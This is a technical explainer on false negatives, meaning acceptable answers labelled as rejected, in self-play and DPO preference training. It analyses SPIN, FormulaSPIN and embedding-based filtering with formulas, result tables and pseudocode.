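# False negatives among a model's own rejected answers: how to find them, filter them and choose the cut-off

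## Training on a model's own answers as rejected examples

In language model training, a false negative is an acceptable answer that a dataset presents as the worse of two. Training by comparison needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. People who build these datasets often already have the better answer, because someone wrote or approved it for an earlier stage of training. For the worse one, they use the model's own answer and assume without checking that it is not as good. If that answer is acceptable, it becomes a false negative, and training pushes the model away from it.

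A language model answers a prompt $x$ one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning each possible next token a probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, written $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Sampling a response means drawing one at random according to these probabilities, so a single prompt can yield many different responses.

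### Supervised fine-tuning

A model fresh from its first training on raw text can continue a passage but does not reliably answer requests. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT): developers collect prompts with approved answers and raise the probability that the model gives those answers. The approved answer to a prompt is the target. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, write the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

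$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q,\; y \sim p_{\text{data}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts drawn from a distribution $q$ and targets drawn from a distribution $p_{\text{data}}$. The loss is smallest when $p_\theta$ equals $p_{\text{data}}$, meaning that the model gives each answer exactly as often as the source of the targets would. That source can be another model. For example, OpenAI's models generated the dialogues in UltraChat200k, the SFT dataset in several experiments on this subject.

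SFT trains only on good answers, so nothing in the loss ranks a valid answer above a plausible faulty one. Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (2026) make this point in *TOUMAII* about tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate other software. More passes over the same answers also soon bring little improvement. Chen and colleagues found that a second and third pass over UltraChat200k improved the average benchmark score by no more than 1%.

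### The preference pair and the DPO loss

A preference pair adds the missing contrast. It consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. In the classical procedure the model produces two answers, a person picks one, and developers train a separate reward model on many such choices to score how good an answer is. They then tune the language model to earn high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly. Their loss, the DPO loss, is

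$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

- $D$ is the dataset of pairs, $y_w$ the preferred answer ("w" for winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one ("l" for loser).
- $p_\theta$ is the model in training. $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy, normally of the model as SFT left it.
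- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how closely training holds the model to the reference. A common value is 0.1.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Each term $\beta \log (p_\theta / p_{\text{ref}})$ acts as an implicit reward, which is positive if the model is more likely than the reference to give the answer and negative if it is less likely. The loss falls as the preferred answer's reward rises relative to the rejected one's. Each training step therefore pushes the probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w))$, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get the largest weight.

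At the first step the model and the reference are identical, so both rewards are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ and a weight of one half. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$ the loss only drops to about 0.63, so training still pushes the two probabilities apart strongly. The loss does not depend on whether the rejected answer is actually worse than the preferred one.

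Rafailov and colleagues derive the loss from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of choice. In it, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between the answers' true rewards. Even a surprising label is then evidence, because somebody compared the two answers and chose one. When an answer is labelled as rejected only because of who wrote it, nobody has compared the pair, so the label provides no such evidence about it.

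### Why use the model's own answers

The main attraction of using a model's own answers as rejected examples is that it is cheaper than paying for comparisons by people or by a strong commercial model, both of which are expensive. In *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) observe that any team that has done SFT already has good answers, and can sample as many others from its own model as its computing time allows. They sample 32 or 64 answers per prompt and use no annotators at any stage.

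Self-generated responses also contain the mistakes that the model itself makes. A rejected answer from another model may contain errors that the model in training isn't prone to, and lowering that answer's probability then changes little. Liu and colleagues believe this partly explains why their method, Self-Contrast, beat DPO on ordinary preference data, though they ran no experiment to isolate the effect.

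They also argue that good answers to a prompt resemble one another while bad answers differ in countless ways, so most of the information lies in the bad ones. This is persuasive for arithmetic, but less so for their own example of a person who asks what to do about insomnia, where two good answers may have little in common beyond the topic.

Rejecting generated answers that differ from a reference is current practice. Pötzsch and colleagues, who describe DPO as a standard stage of open training recipes, built 4.5 million pairs of tool calls this way. They preferred the reference call in each pair and rejected a generated call if it differed measurably. The rejected calls came from six small models, not only from the model they later trained. They removed 2.8 million of 9.65 million candidate pairs because the generated call matched the reference on every component of the score, so even small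 models reproduced the approved answer 29% of the time. Checking for such matches misses acceptable answers that differ from the reference.

### SPIN, step by step

Chen and colleagues introduced SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which made the shortcut popular. SPIN needs an SFT dataset and a model already trained on it.

1. For every prompt in the dataset, sample one response from the current model.
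2. Form a pair in which the target is the preferred answer and the sampled response is the rejected one.
3. Train the model on these pairs. The general form of the loss allows several functions, but with the logistic one, which the authors use, it is the DPO loss with the current model as the reference.
4. Put the newly trained model in the place of the current one and go back to the first step.

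The paper describes this as a game between two versions of one model. The newer version learns to tell the target answers from the older version's answers, then generates the answers for the next round. The main experiment started with a 7-billion-parameter model and ran four rounds, using 50,000 prompts from UltraChat200k. From the second round on, the training data combined the previous round's responses with the new ones. The model's average over six standard benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second added 1.32, and later gains shrank towards zero. So the method can work without anyone checking the labels, and false negatives evidently don't prevent this.

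Chen and colleagues print one pair that shows how rough the labels can be. The prompt is a question about the most popular form of transport among commuters in Southampton, England. The target answer is a disclaimer about lacking current data, followed by the answer "buses". The rejected answer puts cars first, at 55%, and includes other exact percentages, which Chen and colleagues reasonably suspect are invented. But cars may be a better answer than buses. A survey by the Walk Wheel Cycle Trust found that in 2023, 46% of residents of the Southampton area travelled by car, van or motorcycle five or more days a week, and 7% by public transport. Those figures cover all travel, not only commuting, so they do not settle the question, but they make it hard to call the target right and the rejected answer wrong. Training on this pair discourages the model from inventing statistics, but also from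 giving a probably correct answer.

### What happens as training succeeds

Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN has a natural stopping point. Provided that some setting of the parameters reproduces the target distribution exactly, a model that has reached that distribution already minimises the loss. A model that has not reached it can still improve, for a suitable choice of $\lambda$ (the counterpart of $\beta$). They also show what an ideal round of training does to each answer:

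$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda},$$

where $p_t$ is the model before the round and $p_{t+1}$ the model after it. An answer becomes more likely if the model gives it less often than the targets do, and less likely if the model gives it more often.

None of this depends on the quality of the answers. Suppose a prompt can be answered with two equally good phrasings, and 90% of targets would use phrasing A and 10% phrasing B, while the model uses each half the time. With $\lambda = 2$, one ideal round moves the model to 75% A and 25% B. Phrasing B loses half its probability because it is rarer in the data. That is the correct result if the aim is to imitate the targets, but if the aim is to teach the model which answers are good, every rejected B is a mislabelled example.

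The same theorem undermines the assumption on which the labels rest. At the optimum, the target and the sampled response are two draws from one distribution. By symmetry the sample is then better than the target exactly as often as it is worse, whatever scale of quality one applies, so at most half of the rejected answers can be worse than their targets. Before that point the assumption holds more often, but it weakens with every round that brings the model closer. (When the sample is identical to the target, the loss becomes a constant and the pair gives no guidance at all, which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, connect with instability in later rounds.)

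Measurements support this when training does change the model's output. Xie (2026), in *FormulaSPIN*, trained a model to write spreadsheet formulas using a variant of SPIN and ran each sampled formula to check whether it gave the same result as the target. The share of matching formulas rose from 83.9% in the first batch to 88.3% in the fourth. The trend is less clear in open-ended chat. Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, used GPT-4o-mini to compare SPIN's samples with their targets. It rated around 30% of the samples as good as or better than their targets in every round, and the share did not rise steadily. They also found that the model's output hardly changed after the first round, which may explain the lack of a steady rise.

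### Kinds of rejected answers

A rejected sample, or negative, is any answer labelled as the worse one in a pair. It is a true negative if it really is wrong or worse than the target, and a false negative if it is acceptable. Some true negatives are more useful for training than others. A hard negative is close to a good answer and difficult to tell from one. A weak negative is so poor or off-topic that the model learns little from rejecting it. No fixed line separates hard from weak, and an error that is hard for a small model to recognise may be obvious to a larger one.

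An arithmetic problem that Liu and colleagues use as an example makes the differences visible. Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each; how many does he have now? Let the target be "Two cans hold 2 × 3 = 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. Roger has 11 tennis balls." A model might produce these four answers (made up for illustration):

| Sampled answer | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| He buys 6 more balls, so now he has 11. | False negative | Correct, and much like the target |
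| Two cans hold 2 × 3 = 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 12. Roger has 12 tennis balls. | Hard negative | One slip in an otherwise perfect copy of the target |
| Tennis balls are usually yellow and come in cans. | Weak negative | Does not address the question |
| First can: six, seven, eight. Second can: nine, ten, eleven. | False negative that looks wrong | Correct, but it counts instead of calculating and never writes "11" |

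SPIN would treat any of the four answers as a rejected example. The answer that ends in 12 shares nearly all its words with the target, while the answer that counts up to eleven shares almost none. This is a problem for any filter that relies on resemblance to the target, as Self-Contrast's does.

The precision of a rejected set is the share of its members that are true negatives. Here it is two out of four, or 50%. Liu and colleagues call this figure "data accuracy". They mostly call an acceptable answer among the rejected a "false negative", but in several places they call the same error a "false positive".

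### Three yardsticks for "acceptable"

All these definitions depend on what counts as acceptable, and studies use at least three tests.

One can check whether the answer is correct without comparing it to the target. This is easy for arithmetic, but judging advice on insomnia takes an expert, and experts may disagree.

One can instead check whether the answer is equivalent to the target. Xie runs both formulas on the same table and compares the results, so A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 passes when the target is SUM(A1:A5). The two formulas can still differ on another table. If one of the cells contained text, SUM would skip it and the chain of plus signs would return an error. Pötzsch and colleagues compare function names and arguments instead of results. In one of their pairs, a request for the price of Bitcoin, the generated call differs from the reference only in having "USD" instead of "usd". It scores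 0.79 out of 1 and goes into the dataset as a rejected answer, which is correct only if the receiving software is case-sensitive. Equivalence checks also depend on the target being correct. Pötzsch and colleagues acknowledge that some of their references may be wrong, and that their rejected calls may include valid alternatives.

Another test is whether a reward model rates the answer at least as high as the target. Liu and colleagues use Starling-RM-7B-alpha for this, and count a rejected answer as a true negative if it scores lower than its target. The test works for open-ended prompts, but the result depends on the quality of the target. A correct but curt answer can fail against an excellent target, and a mediocre one can pass against a poor target. Poor targets exist even where correctness is easy to check. Xie manually inspected 500 spreadsheet examples and judged that about 18% of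 the target formulas could have been more concise or more idiomatic.

The tests for a false negative give different results on a pair from UltraChat200k that Yang and colleagues print. The prompt asks for a thorough review of a recently bought item of clothing. The target refuses, saying that a model can neither buy clothes nor review them. The sampled answer describes the fit and fabric of a soft blue blouse that the writer claims to have bought recently. By the equivalence test, this answer is a true negative, since a review is not equivalent to a refusal. Yang and colleagues, who use a language model as the scorer instead of a reward model, present it as a case where the sample is better than the target, which makes it a false negative. Whether the answer is correct in itself depends on how the prompt is read. It is acceptable as a piece of writing to order but false as a statement of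 fact, because there was no blouse. A developer who wants a helpful writing assistant would remove this answer from the rejected set, while one who wants a model that never claims experiences it has not had would keep it there.

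## How common acceptable answers are among the rejected, and what they do to training

False negatives are convenient to count in spreadsheet formulas because a program can check the formulas. Xie counted them this way in every round of training. Xie first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with supervised fine-tuning on NL2Formula-70K, which contains 70,799 questions about tables, each with a formula that answers it. Xie then ran four rounds of self-play.

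### Counting false negatives in formulas

For each round, Xie reports the share of sampled formulas that were identical to the target, the share that gave the same result as the target, and the share that had syntax errors. The first two shares add up to more than 100%, so the formulas with the same result must include the identical ones. Subtracting the first share from the second gives the share of formulas that look different from the target but give the same result, which are the false negatives by the equivalence test.

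| Share of sampled formulas | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the target | 71.4% | 73.8% | 75.2% | 76.1% |
| Different formula, same result | 12.5% | 11.8% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Different result (the remainder) | 11.5% | 11.1% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Syntax error | 4.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 1.8% |

In round 1, 24.0% of the samples differed from the target formula but had no syntax errors. Just over half of these (52%, or 12.5% of all samples) gave the right result, and by round 4 the share was 55%. So a developer who rejects all such formulas is wrong slightly more often than right.

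Plain SPIN also rejects the formulas with syntax errors, which are true negatives. Its rejected set has a precision of 56% in round 1 and 49% in round 4, excluding identical formulas, which contribute nothing to the loss. Precision fell because the model made fewer real mistakes, not because false negatives became more common among all samples.

The counts are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Xie made them after discarding low-confidence formulas, and reports different figures elsewhere in the paper. There, 15–20% of the formulas generated in each round are equivalent to the target but not identical to it, and 10–12% in early rounds have syntax errors. The discarding may explain the difference, but a syntax error rate of 10–12% is still surprising for a model whose formulas ran successfully 97% of the time on the test set.

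Some of the matches may also be coincidences that wouldn't hold on another table. One of Xie's test questions asks for the highest fourth-quarter sales among products in the "Premium" category. A formula that ignores the category and returns the highest fourth-quarter sales overall would pass whenever the best-selling product that quarter is Premium.

Work on SQL, the standard language for querying databases, gives an idea of how often this happens. *SPFT-SQL* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports two scores for models on the Spider benchmark. The first counts a query as correct if it returns the right result on the original database, and the second also runs it on altered databases. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model for programming tasks, scored 83.5% on the first and 79.2% on the second. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 72.4% and 62.5%.

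Suppose that 4 points of Xie's matching results were coincidences too. All 4 would come out of the 12.5 points, because an identical formula cannot match by accident, and the false-negative share in round 1 would drop from 52% to 35%. (The opposite error, in which a checker fails a correct answer, would push the share up.)

### Counts where nobody can run the answer

In open-ended chat, Yang and colleagues found that roughly 30% of rejected answers equalled the target in quality, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The share was higher for formulas, but a formula only had to give the same result as the target.

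*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used human judges instead, asking 20 participants in Malaysia to rate three answers to each of 107 prompts. Three people judged each answer as acceptable or not, and they could accept as many answers as they liked. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers each won a majority. The published counts imply that if a dataset took the most accepted answer to each prompt as the target and rejected the other two, a majority would find 126 of the 214 rejected answers (59%) acceptable.

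The 79% rate isn't typical, because Chua and colleagues chose value-laden prompts on which people's backgrounds might plausibly matter, and three other models wrote answers meant to cover agreement, disagreement and a balanced view. The raters were also lenient, accepting 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted 65% at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers, almost exactly what the study found. The 79% therefore reflects the raters' leniency more than agreement on particular answers. It does show how easily acceptable answers end up among the rejected when people can approve more than one.

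### Contradictory pairs

Xie illustrates the harm with two prompts that both require the sum of five cells. For the first, the target is SUM(A1:A5) and the model samples A1+A2+A3+A4+A5. For the second, the target and the sample are swapped. Plain SPIN makes the SUM formula more likely and the longer formula less likely on the first prompt, and does the reverse on the second. Because a model generalises between similar prompts, the two updates work against each other, and neither teaches the model which cells to add. Xie calls these contradictory gradients, where a gradient is the direction in which a training step moves the model's parameters.

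Xie does not count these reversals, so their frequency is unknown. They require targets written in inconsistent styles, which are common in the dataset. Xie judged 18.3% of the inspected targets improvable. One was SUMPRODUCT((B:B="X")*(C:C)), which multiplies two whole columns to do the job of the simpler SUMIF(B:B,"X",C:C). The model had written the simpler formula, and plain SPIN would have trained it against doing so.

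### Sorting the samples and weighting the loss

Xie's method, FormulaSPIN, runs every sampled formula and multiplies the loss of its pair by a weight:

- A *Trivial* sample is identical to the target or fails to run. Its weight is 0.
- A *Coarse* sample runs but gives a different result. Its weight is 1.
- A *Fine* sample gives the same result in a different form. Its weight is a small number, $\beta_{\text{med}}$.

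Formulas that fail to run get no weight because their errors are so varied that, in Xie's view, they pull training in inconsistent directions. The weight for Fine samples depends on how many there are in the current round $t$:

$$\beta_{\text{med}}^{(t)} = 0.25 \cdot \frac{\text{number of Fine samples}}{\text{number of Fine samples} + \text{number of Coarse samples}}.$$

Fine samples are false negatives by the equivalence test, but Xie gives them a small penalty instead of a weight of zero, on the grounds that targets are usually shorter and more idiomatic than other formulas with the same result. That is sometimes true. For the question about Premium products, the target uses the modern function MAXIFS, while the fine-tuned model wrote MAX(IF(…)), an older construction that some versions of Excel calculate correctly only if the user enters it with a special key combination. A developer could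 reasonably want to train the model not to use it.

Another of Xie's measurements suggests the opposite. To build an ordinary DPO dataset for comparison, Xie marked the target as preferred whenever the two formulas gave different results, and let GPT-4.1 choose the better formula whenever the results agreed. The model's formula won in 28.8% of the pairs. Only formulas with the right result could win, and by the round 1 counts these make up about 44% of the samples that differ from their targets. If the DPO pairs came from a similar mix, GPT-4.1 preferred the model's formula about two thirds of the time when it had a choice. Training the model towards the target's form would then worsen the style of its formulas more often than improve it.

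### Training with and without the false negatives

Xie trained versions of the model, giving the Fine samples a different weight in each, and scored them on the test set. Exact match is the share of formulas identical to the target, and execution accuracy is the share that give the same result.

| Training | Weight on false negatives | Exact match | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 68.2% | 81.1% |
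| Plain SPIN | 1 | 70.6% | 82.4% |
| FormulaSPIN, zero weight | 0 | 70.1% | 86.9% |
| FormulaSPIN, fixed weight | 0.10 | 72.3% | 85.4% |
| FormulaSPIN, adaptive weight | from the formula above | 74.9% | 87.1% |

Plain SPIN beat supervised fine-tuning on both measures, even though about half of the answers it rejected were acceptable. Rejecting those answers made its gains smaller, and the shortfall grew in later rounds. After the second round, plain SPIN's exact match was 71.9%, close to FormulaSPIN's 72.5%. After the fourth, plain SPIN had fallen to 70.6%, while FormulaSPIN had risen to 74.9%.

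FormulaSPIN, which gives false negatives zero weight and drops formulas that fail to run, raised execution accuracy by 4.5 points over plain SPIN. Xie did not test the two changes separately, so some of the gain may come from dropping the failed formulas. But false negatives far outnumbered syntax errors in every round, so giving them zero weight is the likelier source of most of the gain.

Giving the false negatives zero weight lowered exact match by 4.8 points compared with the adaptive weight, but lowered execution accuracy by only 0.2 points. That 0.2-point difference is smaller than the sampling error of a single score, which is about 0.3 points on a test set of about 10,600 questions. With zero weight, 16.8% of the model's formulas were correct but worded differently from the target, compared with 12.2% with the adaptive weight. Someone who only needs working formulas could therefore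 discard the false negatives and lose almost no accuracy. A small penalty is worth keeping if the formulas need to follow a house style, provided that the targets follow it too.

Xie credits the best result to the adaptive schedule, which is meant to keep the weight low while wrong formulas dominate and raise it once they are rare. By the published counts, however, equivalent formulas already outnumbered wrong ones in round 1, and the weight would be practically constant, rising only from 0.25 × 12.5/24.0 = 0.130 to 0.25 × 12.2/22.1 = 0.138.

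Moving from a fixed weight of 0.10 to a nearly fixed 0.13 seems too small a change to add 2.6 points of exact match and 1.7 of execution accuracy, particularly when a weight of zero also beats 0.10 on execution accuracy. The proportions during training may have been very different from the published ones, or results may vary more between runs than the table suggests. Xie averaged the main results over three runs but gives no spread. Anyone copying the method can rely on the large gap between full weight and little or no weight, but the schedule will probably add little.

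### The same problem in database queries

Xie argues that this failure has no counterpart in SQL, because queries written differently rarely return the same output. Zhang and colleagues, who tried SPIN on SQL, disagree. They give the many correct queries among the rejected answers as one of two reasons SPIN did badly, though they don't count those queries. Their view is more plausible, because SQL has many equivalent conditions. For example, "age > 17" and "age >= 18" select the same rows when ages are whole numbers. Also, NL2Formula-70K consists largely of SQL questions converted to spreadsheets, and it would be odd if equivalent answers were common after the conversion but rare before it.

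SPIN did much worse here than on formulas. Zhang and colleagues applied it to six open models and compared each model's score with its score before any fine-tuning. On BIRD, a benchmark of difficult queries over large databases, all six lost between 7 and 21 points. On the development questions of Spider, an easier benchmark, five lost up to 5.5 points and Llama 3 8B gained 7.5. The other reason Zhang and colleagues give for the poor results is overfitting, because SPIN trains on the same questions repeatedly without adding new ones.

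One set of their results comes close to separating the two causes. All the runs used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and began with supervised training on newly generated queries, which the researchers checked by running them. After this stage alone, the model scored 86.6% on Spider's development questions and 86.8% on its test questions. Adding DPO without checking whether the rejected queries were correct lowered the scores by about 2 points, to 84.7% and 84.6%. Adding self-play with zero weight on correct queries instead raised them by about half a point, to 87.2% and 87.4%. The check wasn't the only difference, because the self-play version also took its rejected queries from the weakest model available and changed that model between rounds.

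### The average effect on a DPO update

The DPO loss itself suggests what to expect from false negatives in general. For a prompt $x$, write $g(y) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the direction in which the parameters must move to make answer $y$ more likely. A training step on one pair moves the parameters along

$$\beta\, w\,\big[g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big).$$

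Liu and colleagues split the update into a part from the preferred answer, $\beta w\, g(y_w)$, and a part from the rejected one, $\beta w\, g(y_l)$. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the averages of these two parts when every rejected answer is a true negative. The average update in that case is $\mu_1 - \mu_2$.

Now suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the rejected answers are false negatives, and that they come from the same distribution as the targets. They contribute $\mu_1$ where a true negative would contribute $\mu_2$, so the average update becomes

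$$\mu_1 - \big[\varepsilon \mu_1 + (1-\varepsilon)\mu_2\big] = (1-\varepsilon)(\mu_1 - \mu_2).$$

False negatives shrink the update but don't change its direction. The update is 70% of its full size with 30% false negatives, and half with 50%. This helps explain why plain SPIN can improve a model despite so many bad labels. When all the rejected answers are false negatives ($\varepsilon = 1$), the update is zero, which fits the stopping point that Chen and colleagues proved for SPIN.

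A higher learning rate can restore the size of the update but not its reliability, because false negatives shrink the average update without shrinking the random variation between pairs. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rejected answers are false negatives, keeping the same signal-to-noise ratio takes about $1/(1-\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, which is about twice as many at 30% false negatives and four times as many at 50%. Sampling more answers per prompt is an easy way to get some of the extra pairs.

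The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so making some answers more likely makes others less likely. When the model generates the rejected answers itself, sampling at its own probabilities, the average of $g(y)$ over them is therefore exactly zero at the first step. Every pair has the same weight at that step, so the push away from the model's bad answers cancels the push away from its good ones, leaving only $\mu_1$, the direction of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Unfiltered rejected answers have an average effect only once the model has moved away from the version that produced them. Removing the false negatives ends the cancellation immediately and, under the assumption above, multiplies the first update by $1/(1-\varepsilon)$.

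### What the average leaves out

False negatives do not really come from the same distribution as the targets, because the model wrote them. If their average contribution is $\mu_3$ instead of $\mu_1$, the update gains a second term:

$$(1-\varepsilon)(\mu_1 - \mu_2) + \varepsilon(\mu_1 - \mu_3).$$

This extra term pushes the model away from its own acceptable answers and towards the targets' wording. That is consistent with Xie's ablations, in which a small weight on false negatives produced more exact matches than a weight of zero.

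This reduces variety, since rare forms lose out, as phrasing B did in the earlier example. That can matter in practice, because voting over several attempts only helps if the attempts differ. When Xie let the finished model write ten formulas per question and kept the result that most of them gave, accuracy on 128 test questions rose from 86.7% to 93.8%.

The weights $w$ also change during training. A pair's weight falls once the model learns to tell the target from the wrong answer. If the rejected answer is as good as the target, the weight stays at about one half, because the model has no general way to tell the two apart. If training has produced a reward gap of 2 on the true negatives and none on the false ones, the weights are 0.12 and 0.50, and false negatives that make up 30% of the pairs carry 64% of the total weight. If the answers are interchangeable, the updates from false negatives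 still cancel on average, but they add noise. A model that goes over the same pairs more than once can also reduce its loss by memorising which answer had which label.

Contradictory pairs cancel out in the formula for the average, but each one still moves the parameters, and the next one has to move them back.

### Why SPIN declines after a few rounds

False negatives are an obvious possible cause when a model gets worse over several rounds of SPIN. Yang and colleagues expect them to make chat performance fluctuate and possibly decline. Two papers by an overlapping team report the decline but attribute it to the form of the loss.

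*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports results for Mistral-7B and proposes a method, also called SPACE, to replace SPIN. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang and colleagues) reports results for Zephyr-7B and proposes T-SPIN as the replacement. Both papers use 50,000 prompts from UltraChat200k, as the original SPIN experiment did, and both run five rounds. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks, but the two papers use somewhat different sets of ten.

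| Average score | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| SPACE, Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| SPIN, Zephyr-7B | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN, Zephyr-7B | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

SPIN's average score peaked in round 3 on both models and then fell by between half a point and a point, though it stayed above its starting value. Some individual test scores changed more. On Mistral-7B, most of the loss came from the GSM8K arithmetic problems, where the score fell from 40.3% in round 3 to 34.7% in round 5. On Zephyr-7B, scores on several knowledge tests fell, while the instruction-following score rose by 8 points.

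Both papers attribute the decline to SPIN's loss, which depends only on the gap between two rewards. That gap is zero when the sampled answer is identical to the target. SPACE avoids this by training the model to classify each answer separately as a target or a sample. T-SPIN adds a third answer, sampled from the model before the first round, and trains the model to rank its newer answers above that one. It also drops the reference model from the reward.

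The argument about identical answers is weak as an explanation of the decline. A pair of identical answers produces no update, so it can slow training down but cannot make the model worse. Identical answers must also be very rare in chat, where responses run to whole paragraphs. They are common in formulas, at over 70% of samples, yet FormulaSPIN improved in every round with a loss that depends on the same gap. (It discards identical pairs, but that removes nothing from the update.)

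Other observations in the two papers are stronger evidence against the loss. In SPIN's first round on Mistral-7B, the reward of the target answers fell, but the gap still widened because the reward of the sampled answers fell faster. A loss that depends only on the gap cannot prevent this, whether the rejected answers are good or bad. In the second round on Zephyr-7B, the target had the higher reward in nearly half of the pairs even though the model was still more likely to give the sampled answer. This mismatch occurs because the reward measures change relative to the reference model. When Wang and colleagues removed the reference model without adding the third answer, the average dipped in round 2 and then rose to 41.79 by round 5, with no late decline. That version still depends on the gap between two answers, which suggests that the reference model matters more than the vanishing gap.

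SPACE and T-SPIN reject every sample, as SPIN does, without checking whether any are acceptable, yet both kept improving for five rounds. False negatives alone therefore cannot explain SPIN's decline in chat. On formulas, however, Xie kept SPIN's loss and changed only the weights of the samples, and the decline disappeared there too. A developer whose model gets worse from round to round can try a different loss or cleaner rejected answers. None of these experiments tested the two changes separately and together on the same data, so they do not show how much cleaner answers would add to a different loss.

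## Filtering by embedding similarity to the target, step by step

Xie could remove false negatives because a program can run a spreadsheet formula and compare the result. Most prompts in a chat dataset can't be checked this way. Self-Contrast, the method of Liu and colleagues, instead compares the sampled answers for each prompt with the target. It sets aside the most similar ones, since these may be acceptable, and takes the rejected answers from the rest.

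### The procedure

A text-embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and its developers train it to give similar texts similar vectors. Liu and colleagues use UAE-Large-V1, an open English model whose vectors contain 1,024 numbers. If $e(y)$ is the vector for a text $y$, the similarity between a target $y^*$ and a response $y$ is

$$s(y^*, y) = \frac{e(y^*) \cdot e(y)}{\lVert e(y^*) \rVert \, \lVert e(y) \rVert}.$$

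The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths, which leaves the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The embedding model receives the two answers but not the prompt.

The full procedure has six steps:

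1. Fine-tune a model on the prompts and targets. Liu and colleagues train Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for one pass over the data with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. For UltraChat they start from a model that others had already fine-tuned.
2. Sample 32 responses to each prompt, or 64 if training will use 16 rejected answers per prompt. The temperature and top-p settings are both 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities as they are and excludes no token, however unlikely. In the example commands that Liu and colleagues published with their code, a response can be up to 2,048 tokens long.
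3. Embed the target and the responses, and compute each response's similarity to the target.
4. Rank the responses within each prompt and drop the most similar ones. The kept share $a$ is 25% for the chat datasets UltraChat and Nectar, and 75% for HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers.
5. Draw $m$ different responses at random from the kept share and pair each with the target. Liu and colleagues tried values of $m$ from 1 to 16.
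6. Train the fine-tuned model on the pairs with DPO, using $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Each batch contains $128m$ pairs, so the average number of prompts in a batch stays the same whatever $m$ is.

In pseudocode:

```
model = fine_tune(base_model, prompts, targets)
pairs = []

for prompt, target in dataset:
    responses = sample(model, prompt, n=32, temperature=1.0, top_p=1.0)
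    t = embed(target)
    ranked = sort(responses, key = cosine(t, embed(response)), lowest first)
    kept = first (a * 32) entries of ranked
    for r in random_draw(kept, m, all_different=True):
        pairs.append(prompt, preferred=target, rejected=r)

train_dpo(model, pairs, beta=0.1, reference=frozen copy of model)
```

The random draw in step 5 only matters when $m$ is small. The filter keeps a quarter of the responses, which is 8 out of 32 or 16 out of 64, so a developer who wants that many rejected answers per prompt has to use all of them. Prompts with very short answers may not yield enough different responses, so the developer must then accept fewer pairs or sample more responses.

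### What the filter costs

The embedding model is small, with 326 million parameters according to *UAE-Large v1*, a page by the hosting company Together AI. The reward model that Liu and colleagues use for comparison has about 7 billion. A common estimate is that a model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. In Nectar, the average prompt has 146 tokens and the average response 256. If sampled responses are about as long, scoring 32 of them and the target with the reward model takes roughly 34 times as much arithmetic as embedding them, partly because the reward model also processes the prompt. Embedding adds only about 5% to the computation needed to sample the responses.

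A language-model judge would have to read the prompt, the target and the response for each judgement. The 18,000 Nectar prompts that Liu and colleagues use would require 576,000 judgements and about 380 million tokens, not counting the instructions and the verdicts.

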